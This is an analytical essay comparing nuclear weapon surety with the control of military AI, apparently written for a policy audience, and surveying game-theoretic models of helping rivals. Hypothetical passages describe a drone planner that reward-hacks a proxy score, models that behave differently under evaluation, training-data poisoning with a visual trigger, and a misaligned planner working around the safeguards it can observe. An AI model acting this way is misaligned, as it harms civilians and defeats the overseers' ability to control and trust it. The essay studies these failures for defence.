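# Safety, security, use control and loss of control: four reasons to want a rival's military AI kept under control

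## Nuclear surety and the question about a rival's AI weapons

Nuclear surety is the American term for keeping nuclear weapons safe from accidents, secure against thieves and disloyal insiders, and under positive control, so that they are used only when a lawful authority orders it. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence into their weapons, which creates a counterpart to each of these three dangers. AI also adds a fourth danger, that a system may pursue aims nobody gave it.

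A government has obvious reasons to guard its own weapons against all this, but it is harder to settle whether it should also want its rivals to do so, and help them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a precedent in which the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming without permission.

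### The always/never rule

Insiders sum up the aim of surety as the always/never rule. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, states that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of the US arsenal, named a documentary film after the rule and listed accident, equipment failure, human mistake and malicious intent as the ways "never" could fail. The two requirements are in tension, because every lock that helps prevent an unwanted detonation must also open for an authorized one.

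The categories of surety developed one at a time. Reliability came first, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer who spent three decades on such work. In the 1940s the United States had material for only a few bombs, so designers at Los Alamos aimed for less than one dud in fifty thousand uses. In the 1950s, when more material was available, a committee relaxed the goal to one in a hundred.

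Physical security mattered from the beginning. At first, crews kept the fissile core apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it only on the way to war, so accidental nuclear explosions were not much of a concern. In the mid-1950s, manufacturers began to seal the fissile material inside the high explosive at the factory. Depots and aircraft then held complete weapons, and engineers had to show that a crash or a fire would not set one off. Use control came last, in the late 1950s, after the United States had stationed weapons in other NATO countries and officials began to worry that someone might fire one without orders.

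### Safety

The Department of Defense handbook describes safety as the measures that minimize the chance of a nuclear detonation through accidents, errors, acts of nature or unauthorized actions. A detonation counts as nuclear once fission or fusion releases more energy than four pounds of TNT. Three numerical limits apply to every US weapon, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the current order for the agency that designs and builds the weapons, repeats them:

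- In normal conditions, a weapon may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear detonation over its whole lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, that chance may be at most one in a million per accident.
- If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Normal conditions are those in storage, transport and combat that a weapon must survive and still work reliably. Abnormal conditions include a plane crash, a lightning strike, a shipboard fire and a bullet strike. The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it, because after that detonation is intended.

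The first limit covers a weapon's whole lifetime in normal conditions, while the second applies once an accident has happened. If a stockpile of 4,000 weapons only just met both limits, the combined lifetime risk in normal conditions would be about four in a million. Thirty serious accidents would add about thirty in a million, so most of the permitted risk would come from accidents. These limits are ceilings for designers, not measured frequencies, because nobody can run enough tests to measure risks this small. The Department of Energy acknowledges that "prevent" cannot mean an absolute guarantee.

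Designers meet the limits largely with two kinds of component, the stronglink and the weaklink. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that can set off the weapon, and the stronglink is the gateway that lets the proper signal through. It works like an electrical combination lock, opening only for one pattern of long and short pulses, which engineers choose so that lightning or static could not plausibly produce it. Any other pattern locks it in the safe position. Each firing set has two stronglinks. A human must enter the pattern for the first, and the weapon may not store that pattern. The second opens when sensors detect the flight path that the weapon should follow to its target.

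A fierce enough fire would destroy both the barrier and the stronglinks, so the weapon also has a weaklink, a component it needs in order to detonate. The weaklink fails at lower levels of heat or shock than the stronglinks do. In burning jet fuel, the weaklink fails first, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the stronglinks fail.

This is why the handbook distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that a weapon performs as its designers intended. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, the usual requirement for reliability is 0.9 or above. By that standard, up to one weapon in ten may fail to work, whereas no more than one accident in a million may end in a nuclear explosion. Reliability also requires different engineering, because it depends on parts working, while safety depends on how they fail, preferably in a way that needs no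 power or human action. For example, a weaklink that melts helps prevent a nuclear explosion, but it also leaves the weapon unable to work as intended.

Simple arithmetic shows the tension between reliability and safety. Let *p* be the chance that a component fails to operate on command, and *q* the chance that it operates by accident. Stevens reports that the designers of early bombs fitted their detonators with two bridgewires in parallel, so that either one was enough. Such a pair fails to operate on command with probability *p*², but operates by accident with a probability of nearly 2*q*. Two stronglinks in series have the opposite effect, because both have to open. They open by accident with probability *q*² and fail to open on command with a probability of nearly 2*p*. If *p* and *q* are both one in a thousand, using two stronglinks instead of one reduces the chance of accidental operation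 to one in a million, but doubles the chance of a dud to two in a thousand. This gain in safety depends on the two stronglinks being independent. A single flaw that opened both would put the risk back near one in a thousand, which is a good reason to give them different patterns.

### Security

Security means protecting the weapon from people who mean harm. The US standard requires denying unauthorized access to the weapon and, if that fails, doing whatever is necessary to regain the weapon immediately. Fences, sensors and armed guards provide most of the protection against outsiders but are much less effective against someone with a pass.

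The two-person rule guards against insiders. At least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorized step. To qualify, candidates go through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel file, a check of their qualifications and an interview, and officials keep evaluating them for as long as they hold the job. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that sets current military policy, also bars people with access to secret information about how to get past a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team that can reach a weapon.

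### Use control

Use control means the measures that allow authorized use of a weapon and block deliberate unauthorized use. The best-known device is the permissive action link, or PAL, which prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code, even if a trained crew has the weapon and the aircraft. Other devices let operators disable a warhead without an explosion, or automatically destroy critical parts when they detect tampering. The United States does not install every such feature on every weapon.

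Stevens defines use control as the probability that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation, given that physical security has failed. He adds that nobody can put a meaningful number on it, because it depends on who the adversary is. Unlike lightning, a thief may study the lock first. So there is no public one-in-a-million figure for use control. The Department of Energy instead requires features that preclude or delay an unauthorized detonation, and keeps the required delay times in a classified attachment. A lock that only delays an adversary is still useful if troops can recapture the weapon in the meantime.

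### Where the categories overlap

The categories overlap. The handbook includes unauthorized actions in its definition of safety and unauthorized use in its definition of security. The Department of Defense acknowledges in a footnote that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of "nuclear surety".

Other official texts divide these categories differently. The Department of Energy sorts unauthorized acts by motive, placing honest mistakes under safety and malevolent acts under use control. It also counts the theft of a weapon, which most people would call a failure of security, as "deliberate unauthorized use". In a companion order, the Department of Energy (2026) lists physical security and access controls among the measures that assure authorized use. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) extends surety to hazardous exposure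 to radioactive materials, and Sandia for a time included reliability as well.

Safety, security and control are grouped together partly because of bureaucratic history and partly because the same hardware can serve more than one of them. A sensor that blocks arming until the weapon is in flight protects against an accident on the runway and also makes it harder for a thief to set the weapon off where it lies. The Department of Defense instruction therefore treats the three as interrelated and forbids decisions about one that don't consider the others.

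The cause of the harm most clearly separates safety, security and use control. If nobody intended the harm, safety has failed. If someone stole the weapon, sabotaged it or abused a position of trust to get at it, security has failed. If someone with a working weapon tries to use it without proper orders, only use control can stop them. When a thief tries to detonate a stolen weapon, security has already failed and use control has to prevent the detonation.

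Writers on AI do not always keep to this division, and the PAL causes the most confusion. Some scholars classify it as a security measure. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American offers of nuclear help to other states, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes his subject as "nuclear safety and security technologies", a category that includes PALs. RAND cites the PAL as a precedent for cooperation on AI safety. A claim that states have shared "safety technology" may therefore refer to a lock that stops disobedient officers from using a weapon, which has no bearing on accidents.

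### Military AI, model weights and misalignment

American surety policy has begun to address software. The Pentagon's December 2024 revision of its surety standards covers unauthorized access by digital as well as physical means. An official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* said the standards had not substantively changed since 1960.

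Military AI is AI that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, command support or cyber operations. Much of it relies on trained models, each of which consists mainly of a file of learned numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice the theft, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from its depot.

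Loss of control through misalignment means that an AI system competently pursues aims its operators did not give it and would not approve. The nuclear categories do not cover this, because a bomb has no aims. An AI system may have no faults, be held by the right people and receive proper orders, and still do something else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes learned deception and the hiding of misaligned goals among the behaviours it covers. Testing is an imperfect remedy because some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The words "through misalignment" are necessary because "loss of control" has an older military meaning. In the Pentagon's instruction, it refers to the United States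 losing custody of a weapon or nuclear material.

### Why offer help, and why welcome it

A state with control methods to share (the helper) has to want to offer them, and its rival (the recipient) has to want to accept them. Each danger, from accident to misalignment, may give the two governments quite different reasons for their decisions.

The reason to help is spillover, the part of the harm from a recipient's failure that falls on the helper. RAND's examples are a geopolitical crisis that starts with the failure of an autonomous military system and a catastrophic accident in China whose effects cross the border. The readiness effect is a reason not to help, because better control can make the recipient's weapons more usable, so that it deploys more of them or keeps them on higher alert. American policymakers declined to share permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan partly because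 they feared that firmer control over launch would encourage Pakistan to hold its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk. With AI, the worry is that help would lead China to put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into military roles.

Some safety methods also improve the model, or can be used to train the skill they measure, as with tests of an AI's ability to hack. RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, and replies that even a few months' lead could matter. That argument is strong for techniques that make models more capable, but very weak for something like a two-person rule on access to weights, because sharing such a rule reveals almost nothing.

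The recipient has no reason to care about spillover as such, but it will welcome help that prevents its own losses, such as dead crews, stolen weapons or a commander who acts alone. Its main worry is that accepting help may reveal weaknesses to the rival, or let in hidden access or a hidden off-switch. The United States takes this danger seriously in its own arsenal, where the Department of Energy runs a programme against the subversion of weapon components. The department's definition of "denial of authorized use" includes even the perception that critical components are not working properly, and a lock from a rival's laboratory would raise that doubt immediately.

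The risk of exposure also grows with the complexity of the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Ding's finding that the more complex nuclear methods required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) applies the same concern to AI and compares the risks of cooperation across four areas of safety research.

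The two governments can therefore value the same help very differently. A fire in a remote munitions depot kills the recipient's soldiers and few other people, so the recipient has good reason to want a better weaklink and the helper has little reason to supply one. The helper's most urgent reason to help is the risk that a rogue commander will fire at its cities. The recipient's government would also dread that launch and the retaliation after it, but preventing it means putting a lock on its own deterrent. Their interests may be directly opposed on readiness, because a recipient may want better control so that it can deploy its weapons more widely, which gives the helper a reason to refuse.

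## What each surety category means for military AI

Directive 3000.09 is the closest thing the United States has to surety standards for AI. It governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest revision to January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was due in early September 2026, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

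### The two sets of rules

The four nuclear standards are in a December 2024 instruction. It replaced the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013) and added the prevention of deliberate unauthorized use to the standards' stated purpose. The table lists each standard beside the nearest requirement in the department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

| Nuclear surety standard | Category | Nearest requirement for autonomous weapons |
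|---|---|---|
| A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear yield | Safety | Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures |
| No inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal or credible abnormal conditions | Safety | Realistic testing, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour; a weapon that cannot keep to its limits of time and area must break off or ask an operator |
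| No unauthorized access or action, physical or digital, that could lead to loss or launch | Security | Anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and resistance to interference by unauthorized parties |
| No deliberate arming, launch or release unless competent authority directs it | Use control | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and must follow the rules of engagement |

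The match is weakest for use control. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The officials approve a type of weapon, not a particular strike. The Department of Defense tells operators to obey the law of war and their rules of engagement, but it does not require the weapons to block a trained operator who is acting without orders.

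The gap matters more as the hardware improves. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous, limiting them to targets an operator has chosen. A nuclear weapon controlled this way would have a rule against launching it but no lock to prevent a launch.

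The directive also groups safety and security together. The Department of Defense defines a "failure" as any inability of the system to perform as intended, and its list of causes includes coding errors and human error alongside enemy cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. This definition suits an engineer who wants the weapon to work regardless of the cause, but it obscures the difference between accidental failures and enemy attacks, which matters to a government deciding what help to offer a rival.

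The directive also has no counterpart to the one-in-a-million limits. Under it, minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. Armed forces expect to use drones every day and hope never to use a nuclear weapon, so they are bound to weigh "always" against "never" differently for the two.

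The directive also doesn't cover everything that can cause a wrongful strike. It exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Software at headquarters that recommends targets could fall outside it, depending on how lawyers read "weapon system". CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closer oversight of any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice.

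Congress may add its own requirements. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would put a policy on autonomous weapons into permanent law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a framework that would require a way for humans to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets.

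### One strike with four possible causes

Suppose an army sends twelve armed drones over a disputed valley at night to destroy missile launchers. An AI planner on a headquarters server chooses their targets and routes. By morning the launchers are still intact, but the drones have burned a column of civilian fuel trucks and killed the drivers.

The simplest explanation is a sensor error, which would be a safety failure because nobody intended the harm. The planner had the right goal and proper orders, but its vision model mistook the trucks for launchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Such models are brittle, meaning their performance can drop rapidly outside their training conditions, even when a person would think the change irrelevant. Repeated tuning can make this worse by fitting the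 model to the place where engineers test it. Tests in similar terrain might have prevented the strike, as might a rule requiring an operator's review whenever two kinds of sensor disagree.

If instead a hostile group stole the cryptographic keys that authenticate messages to the drones and sent its own target list, security failed. The army could have prevented the attack by guarding the ground station, storing the keys in hardware that erases them when someone opens it, and replacing them quickly after a suspected theft. Better target recognition would only have made the group's strike more accurate. If the group had captured the drones, use control would have been the remaining barrier.

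A third possibility is that the colonel in charge ordered the attack during a ceasefire, against instructions. He had valid keys, and the system was working perfectly, so testing and cybersecurity would have made no difference. His decision met the requirement for human judgment, but he had no authority to start the attack. Only use control could have stopped him, for example through a release code held by his superiors or a requirement that a second officer consent before the drones can attack.

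The last explanation is loss of control through misalignment. The developers trained the planner to maximize confirmed kills, and they counted a kill as confirmed when an infrared camera detected a large fire after a strike. Fuel trucks burn brightly and have no air defences, so attacking them earned a higher score than attacking launchers, and the planner learned to send drones after them. It could tell the two apart, so a sharper camera would not have helped. Basing the score on independent checks of what the drones had hit might have helped, as might a test mission with trucks and launchers side by side.

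The Department of Defense's 2023 directive partly covers this kind of failure. It requires the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour and to reprogram them quickly. Both remedies depend on someone noticing the behaviour, ideally before it does damage. The White House addresses the cause more directly with "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. It orders agencies to prioritize research on this, which suggests it doesn't consider the problem solved.

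Investigators with good records could separate the four causes by replaying the mission and changing one thing at a time. Perfect images would remove the sensor error but leave the other three causes. New keys would stop the hijackers but have no effect on the colonel.

A neighbouring state would have none of those records. It would see drones and burning trucks near its border and have to guess the cause. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack, and that this ambiguity could itself be destabilizing in a crisis. Part of the spillover from a rival's failure is therefore the same whatever the cause, because the neighbour may respond to an accident as if it were an attack, but the help that would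 prevent the failure depends on the cause.

### Borderline cases

Poisoned training data is a security failure that looks like an accident. Suppose an enemy agent at a contractor adds several thousand pictures in which every truck with a white stripe is labelled "launcher". The model passes its tests because the test pictures contain no striped trucks, but two years later it identifies a striped truck as a launcher and the army strikes it. If an employee had mislabelled the same pictures by mistake, the data and the strike would be identical, but it would be a safety failure. Better quality checks catch honest mistakes, but an agent who knows those checks can work around them, so the army also needs to vet the people who handle the data and record where each picture came from.

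Poisoning can also change a planner's aims instead of its perception. The planner would then competently pursue something its operators never asked for, which fits the wording of loss of control through misalignment. Sabotage is a more useful label, because a person chose the aim and the army could have caught that person.

A spoofed command is a forged order that appears to come from headquarters. It belongs mainly under use control, because the drones work and are still in their owner's hands, but someone is trying to use them without authority. If the forger needed a stolen key, security has failed too. A false satellite-navigation signal makes a drone miscalculate its position without giving it an order. This is a security matter because an enemy intends the harm, but the best defence is the same cross-checking between sensors that catches accidental errors.

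A supplier's withdrawal of service falls under the "always" half of the always/never rule. Suppose the company that runs the planner disapproves of the war and cuts off access. The army then cannot use a weapon that it has every right to use, even though nobody has stolen anything and no weapon has gone off without permission. The White House says that neither companies nor adversaries may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. It also counts availability as part of AI security, along with confidentiality and integrity.

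The nuclear rules treat suppliers mainly as a route for sabotage. The Department of Defense has its intelligence agency assess threats from suppliers, and the military departments must protect weapon systems against supply chain risks. A company that openly refuses to continue is a different problem. The army could keep its own copy of the model so that the supplier can't switch it off, but thieves would then have one more place to steal it from. A sudden withdrawal could also cause a wrong strike if the drones fall back on yesterday's target list when they lose the planner, so they need a safe default, such as returning home.

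A government that won't let a domestic company hold an off-switch for its military AI is very unlikely to let a rival hold one. Any control method that depends on the helper's servers, updates or continued goodwill will therefore be very hard to offer.

### Where the nuclear model breaks down

Nuclear security is built around custody of an object. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction covers digital attacks but still defines unauthorized access as "close physical proximity" to a weapon. Recapture, the fallback when guards fail, does not work for copied model weights, because the army's own file is still in place and the thief may be on another continent. Locks do not help much, because they stay on the original drone while the thief runs the planner on his own drone. He can also study the copy at leisure to find images that fool it, then use them against the owner's drones.

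The nuclear model fits the physical drones better than it fits the software. Guards, seals and coded locks can protect the drones much as they protect a bomb. The software causes problems for all four of the principles on which the Department of Defense bases nuclear weapon safety: isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence.

Isolation means using a barrier to keep out all significant stray energy. This is feasible for a nuclear weapon in storage because it needs almost nothing from its surroundings. A drone has to take in light, radar returns and often radio messages throughout its flight, so a barrier that blocked them would leave it unable to sense its surroundings. But an enemy can put false information into any of these inputs.

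Incompatibility means that nature would not produce the signal that opens a stronglink. But the mere appearance of a launcher may trigger a drone's attack, and many innocent objects look like launchers.

Inoperability is the principle behind the weaklink, a part that fails early in a fire and keeps the weapon from working. A vision model may instead keep naming targets in unfamiliar terrain after it has become unreliable, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such failures can be difficult to detect. Engineers can still build a crude weaklink around the model, such as a control that disables the drone's weapons after an hour or when the drone leaves a set area. The limits on time and area in the 2023 directive could work in this way.

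Two modest safeguards can add up to a strong one if their failures are independent. Suppose two vision models each mistake a truck for a launcher once in a hundred times, and the drones fire only if both models identify a launcher. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in ten thousand times. But models trained on the same pictures tend to share errors. If half of each model's mistakes are shared, both will be wrong about once in two hundred times, or fifty times as often.

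Nobody can show by testing that an AI weapon fails less than once in a million missions. If the chance of failure on each mission is *p*, the chance of *n* clean missions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean missions to bring that figure under 5%, which takes roughly 3/*p* missions. For one in a million, this is three million missions without a failure, which would take 82 years at a hundred test flights a day. Simulation is much faster, but it measures failures only in the simulated world. Earlier results may no longer hold after the model is updated, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out.

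Nuclear designers can't stage three million plane crashes either, but they can reason from known physics and separate parts. The failure probabilities of two independent stronglinks multiply, so about three thousand clean trials of each can support a combined figure of one in a million. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates to multiply. The White House wants an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. Such a range should expose many failures, but it would not let testers infer the network's reliability from its structure.

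Safeguards for nuclear weapons and military AI differ most in what they have to withstand. Those on nuclear weapons guard against fire, lightning, thieves and disloyal officers, but the weapon itself never tries to get around them. A misaligned AI planner might, working from the inside with valid access, and it could take account of any safeguard it can observe. A planner that has learned from the maintenance manuals and is connected to the weapons could have both the knowledge and the access that American nuclear rules divide between different people, and the interviews and medical evaluations used to screen those people will not work on it.

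One nuclear rule carries over well. A nuclear weapon must not store the pattern that opens its first stronglink, and engineers can similarly keep the release code and the boundary limits on hardware that the planner cannot alter. This would prevent a misaligned planner from sending drones beyond the valley, although the planner could still choose the wrong trucks inside the valley.

### One word for safety and security

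Even these distinctions are easier to make in English than in the languages of America's main rivals. Chinese commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. Nuclear specialists can specify security by using *anbao* in Chinese or adding the word for "physical" in Russian, but these terms are much less established in discussions of AI.

The ambiguity could spoil an offer of help. Suppose American officials propose talks on the "safety" of military drones, meaning methods for testing vision models in unfamiliar terrain. Their Chinese counterparts may think the talks would also cover how China protects its military networks, which it would be especially unwilling to show a rival. Conversely, a Chinese proposal on *anquan* may concern foreign sabotage, while the English translation suggests accident prevention.

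English speakers don't use the word "safety" consistently either. Xiao and colleagues discuss cyber attacks and biological misuse under AI safety, and take both from the *International AI Safety Report*, which is in English. Negotiators would do better to name the cause that worries them, such as a malfunction, a thief or a disobedient officer, because those words translate easily.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have tried to reduce such misunderstandings through an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which began in 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The two teams wrote parallel glossaries, each giving its own side's meanings, instead of negotiating a shared text. The glossaries show where the two sides disagree, but they don't give the two governments a common definition to put into an agreement.

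The American glossary, which Brookings (2024) has since expanded twice, has no entry for safety, security or use control. It defines "loss of control" as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and gives misalignment as one possible reason. By that definition, an army loses control of its drones both when hijackers take them over and when the planner pursues a proxy. The disobedient colonel's case isn't loss of control, because a human is directing the system.

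He may count under another entry, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which covers a technical failure that sets off a chain reaction governments cannot stop. It also covers intentional, accidental or unauthorized use by a government when leaders can no longer judge which actions will escalate. Militia hijackers would not fit the second part because they are not a government. The American entries thus group events mainly by their effect on a crisis rather than by cause, which is how the surety categories group them.

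On the Chinese side, Xiao and colleagues divide the risks of civilian AI differently. They put loss of control over advanced systems at a "technical level", together with hallucinations and models that are hard to interpret, and terrorist use at an "application level". This groups accidents with misalignment and separates both from deliberate misuse. The division is fairly close to the surety categories, except that it has no obvious place for a state's own officer who acts without orders.

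American documents also define the controllability of AI differently. The Brookings glossary includes the ability to understand how a system makes decisions, while the White House definition requires only the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An AI planner that nobody understands could meet the White House definition as long as someone can watch it and switch it off. A Chinese official who relied on the Brookings glossary would therefore expect more from an American promise of "controllable" AI than the White House requires.

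## Models of when help to a rival pays

Even when two governments understand each other's terms, the helper has to work out whether its help would reduce the danger. Political scientists and economists have built formal models of this choice. The older models concern countries that have just acquired nuclear weapons, and most of the newer ones concern rivals racing to deploy a technology that could harm them both.

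### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that embargoes on nuclear technology make a country that builds a bomb anyway more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal. They model the choice this creates for the United States. It can condemn the programme and keep up the embargo, hoping that the country gives up its weapons. It can strike to keep the country from becoming a nuclear power. Or it can assist, conceding that prevention has failed and helping the country make its weapons safer.

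The best option depends partly on whether American leaders are purists, who oppose any new arsenal, or pragmatists, who may accept one and try to limit the danger. It also depends on the other country's size, friendliness to the United States and appetite for risk, and on timing. Feaver and Niou distinguish four phases: before the country has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, and after full deployment.

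By this logic, a pragmatist has most reason to help late in the process. An early offer would give up the chance that pressure might still work. By full deployment there is little left to prevent, and a strike could bring nuclear retaliation. Four American officers reached a similar position in the same year in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). They recommended that the United States consider helping a country only after it has the bomb and other options have run out. They expected critics to object that help would encourage proliferation, conflict with laws and treaties, or disclose American secrets. They also saw a benefit beyond safety, because the helper might gain influence it could later use to slow or reverse the programme.

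Feaver and Niou model dealings with a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what type of opponent it faces and tries to influence the other's guess. Whatever its type, North Korea prefers that the United States never attack, while the United States prefers that North Korea never deploy its weapons. An offer of help would weaken the American position, because a government that offers locks for a weapon seems willing to accept that weapon.

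A strike on an enemy great power with a large arsenal would be close to suicidal, and condemnation is unlikely to change much, so the realistic choice is between assisting and doing nothing. The great power's size favours assistance, but its hostility counts against helping, because any improvement in the readiness of its weapons threatens the helper. The three factors narrow the choice but don't settle it, so a model also has to include what the recipient does with a safer weapon.

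### Risk compensation

People often respond to a safer technology by using it more, or more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the theory, gives aircraft as an example. It estimates that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, fewer would crash in total, because almost nobody would fly. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of crashes. Later ones reduced it, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

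Competition can strengthen the effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company build the same system with less risk, or a more capable system with the same risk as before. If its competitors choose capability, it has a reason to do the same, and the safety gain can disappear. Once companies reach a performance boundary, where more capability is too expensive to be worth pursuing, further safety improvements reduce the total risk.

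*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) applies a similar idea to two states racing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by chance in every period. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that hits both states. At the third level, however, the technology is completely safe, which gives both states a reason to wait.

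The winner's payoff is 0, and a disaster gives each state −1. The loser's payoff lies between these two, and Stafford and colleagues call its size enmity. At an enmity of 0.3, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. The model therefore excludes governments that would rather risk annihilation than let the rival win.

In one of their examples, one state is ahead, enmity is 0.3, and the risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version can vary. If that risk is above about 20%, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If it is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version immediately. Solving the example for a risk of 22% gives a total chance of disaster of about 4% over the whole race. If a helpful scientist reduces the risk per deployment to 16%, the total rises to about 17%. At 5%, the lowest risk the example allows,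 the total is still slightly above 5%.

The same improvement has the opposite effect between bitter enemies. At an enmity of 0.6, both states deploy their most powerful version even when the risk is 22%, and the total chance of disaster is about 24%. Reducing the risk to 16% lowers the total to about 17%, because neither state was holding back before.

This result is awkward for diplomats, who find it easier to help a rival when relations are fairly good. Stafford and colleagues warn policymakers to consider risk compensation before sharing safety insights about weapons with other governments. They suggest it is sometimes better to wait until the research can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also try to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the dangerous one.

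Researchers disagree about how often safety improvements backfire in this way. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because in the model by Trager and his co-authors it requires the restrictive assumptions that the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines the winner. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states choose among only a few versions of the technology, so a small improvement can move them from waiting to full deployment. If states had finer choices, risk compensation would probably reduce the benefit more often than reverse it.

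A state's position in the race also matters. The laggard gambles on deploying early when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance, and the risk then falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. Human players show some of the same behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so attitudes to risk alone do not explain their choices.

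A helper should therefore find out whether fear of failure keeps the recipient from deploying more. If the recipient already fields everything it can, better safety will lead to little extra deployment. But if it has kept an unreliable AI weapon in the laboratory, a modest improvement in safety may be just enough to make it deploy the weapon.

### Recent models of AI races

Several models from 2026 describe competition between AI companies, although parts of them apply to states too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing its own alone. At intermediate risk,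 racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only mutual restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In this model, help with safety can encourage either restraint or racing. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint, though racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. But anything that makes a given gap between capability and safety less dangerous favours racing. A better method for testing AI weapons could have both effects, since it would advance safety research and make a reckless deployment less likely to end badly.

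*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that trust matters as well. In its model, firms see immediately when a competitor stops, but they may doubt that the competitor is rational. When trust in competitors' rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The danger in the model comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a lock on finished weapons would not reduce that danger.

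Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares more safety work with an agreement to slow down. In his baseline, three AI companies each use 5% of their computing power for safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from a scenario and does not present as an estimate. Requiring each company to use 25% for safety reduces the chance to 53.6%, while a common rule on the pace of research reduces it to 4.1%. The safety work helps, but each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

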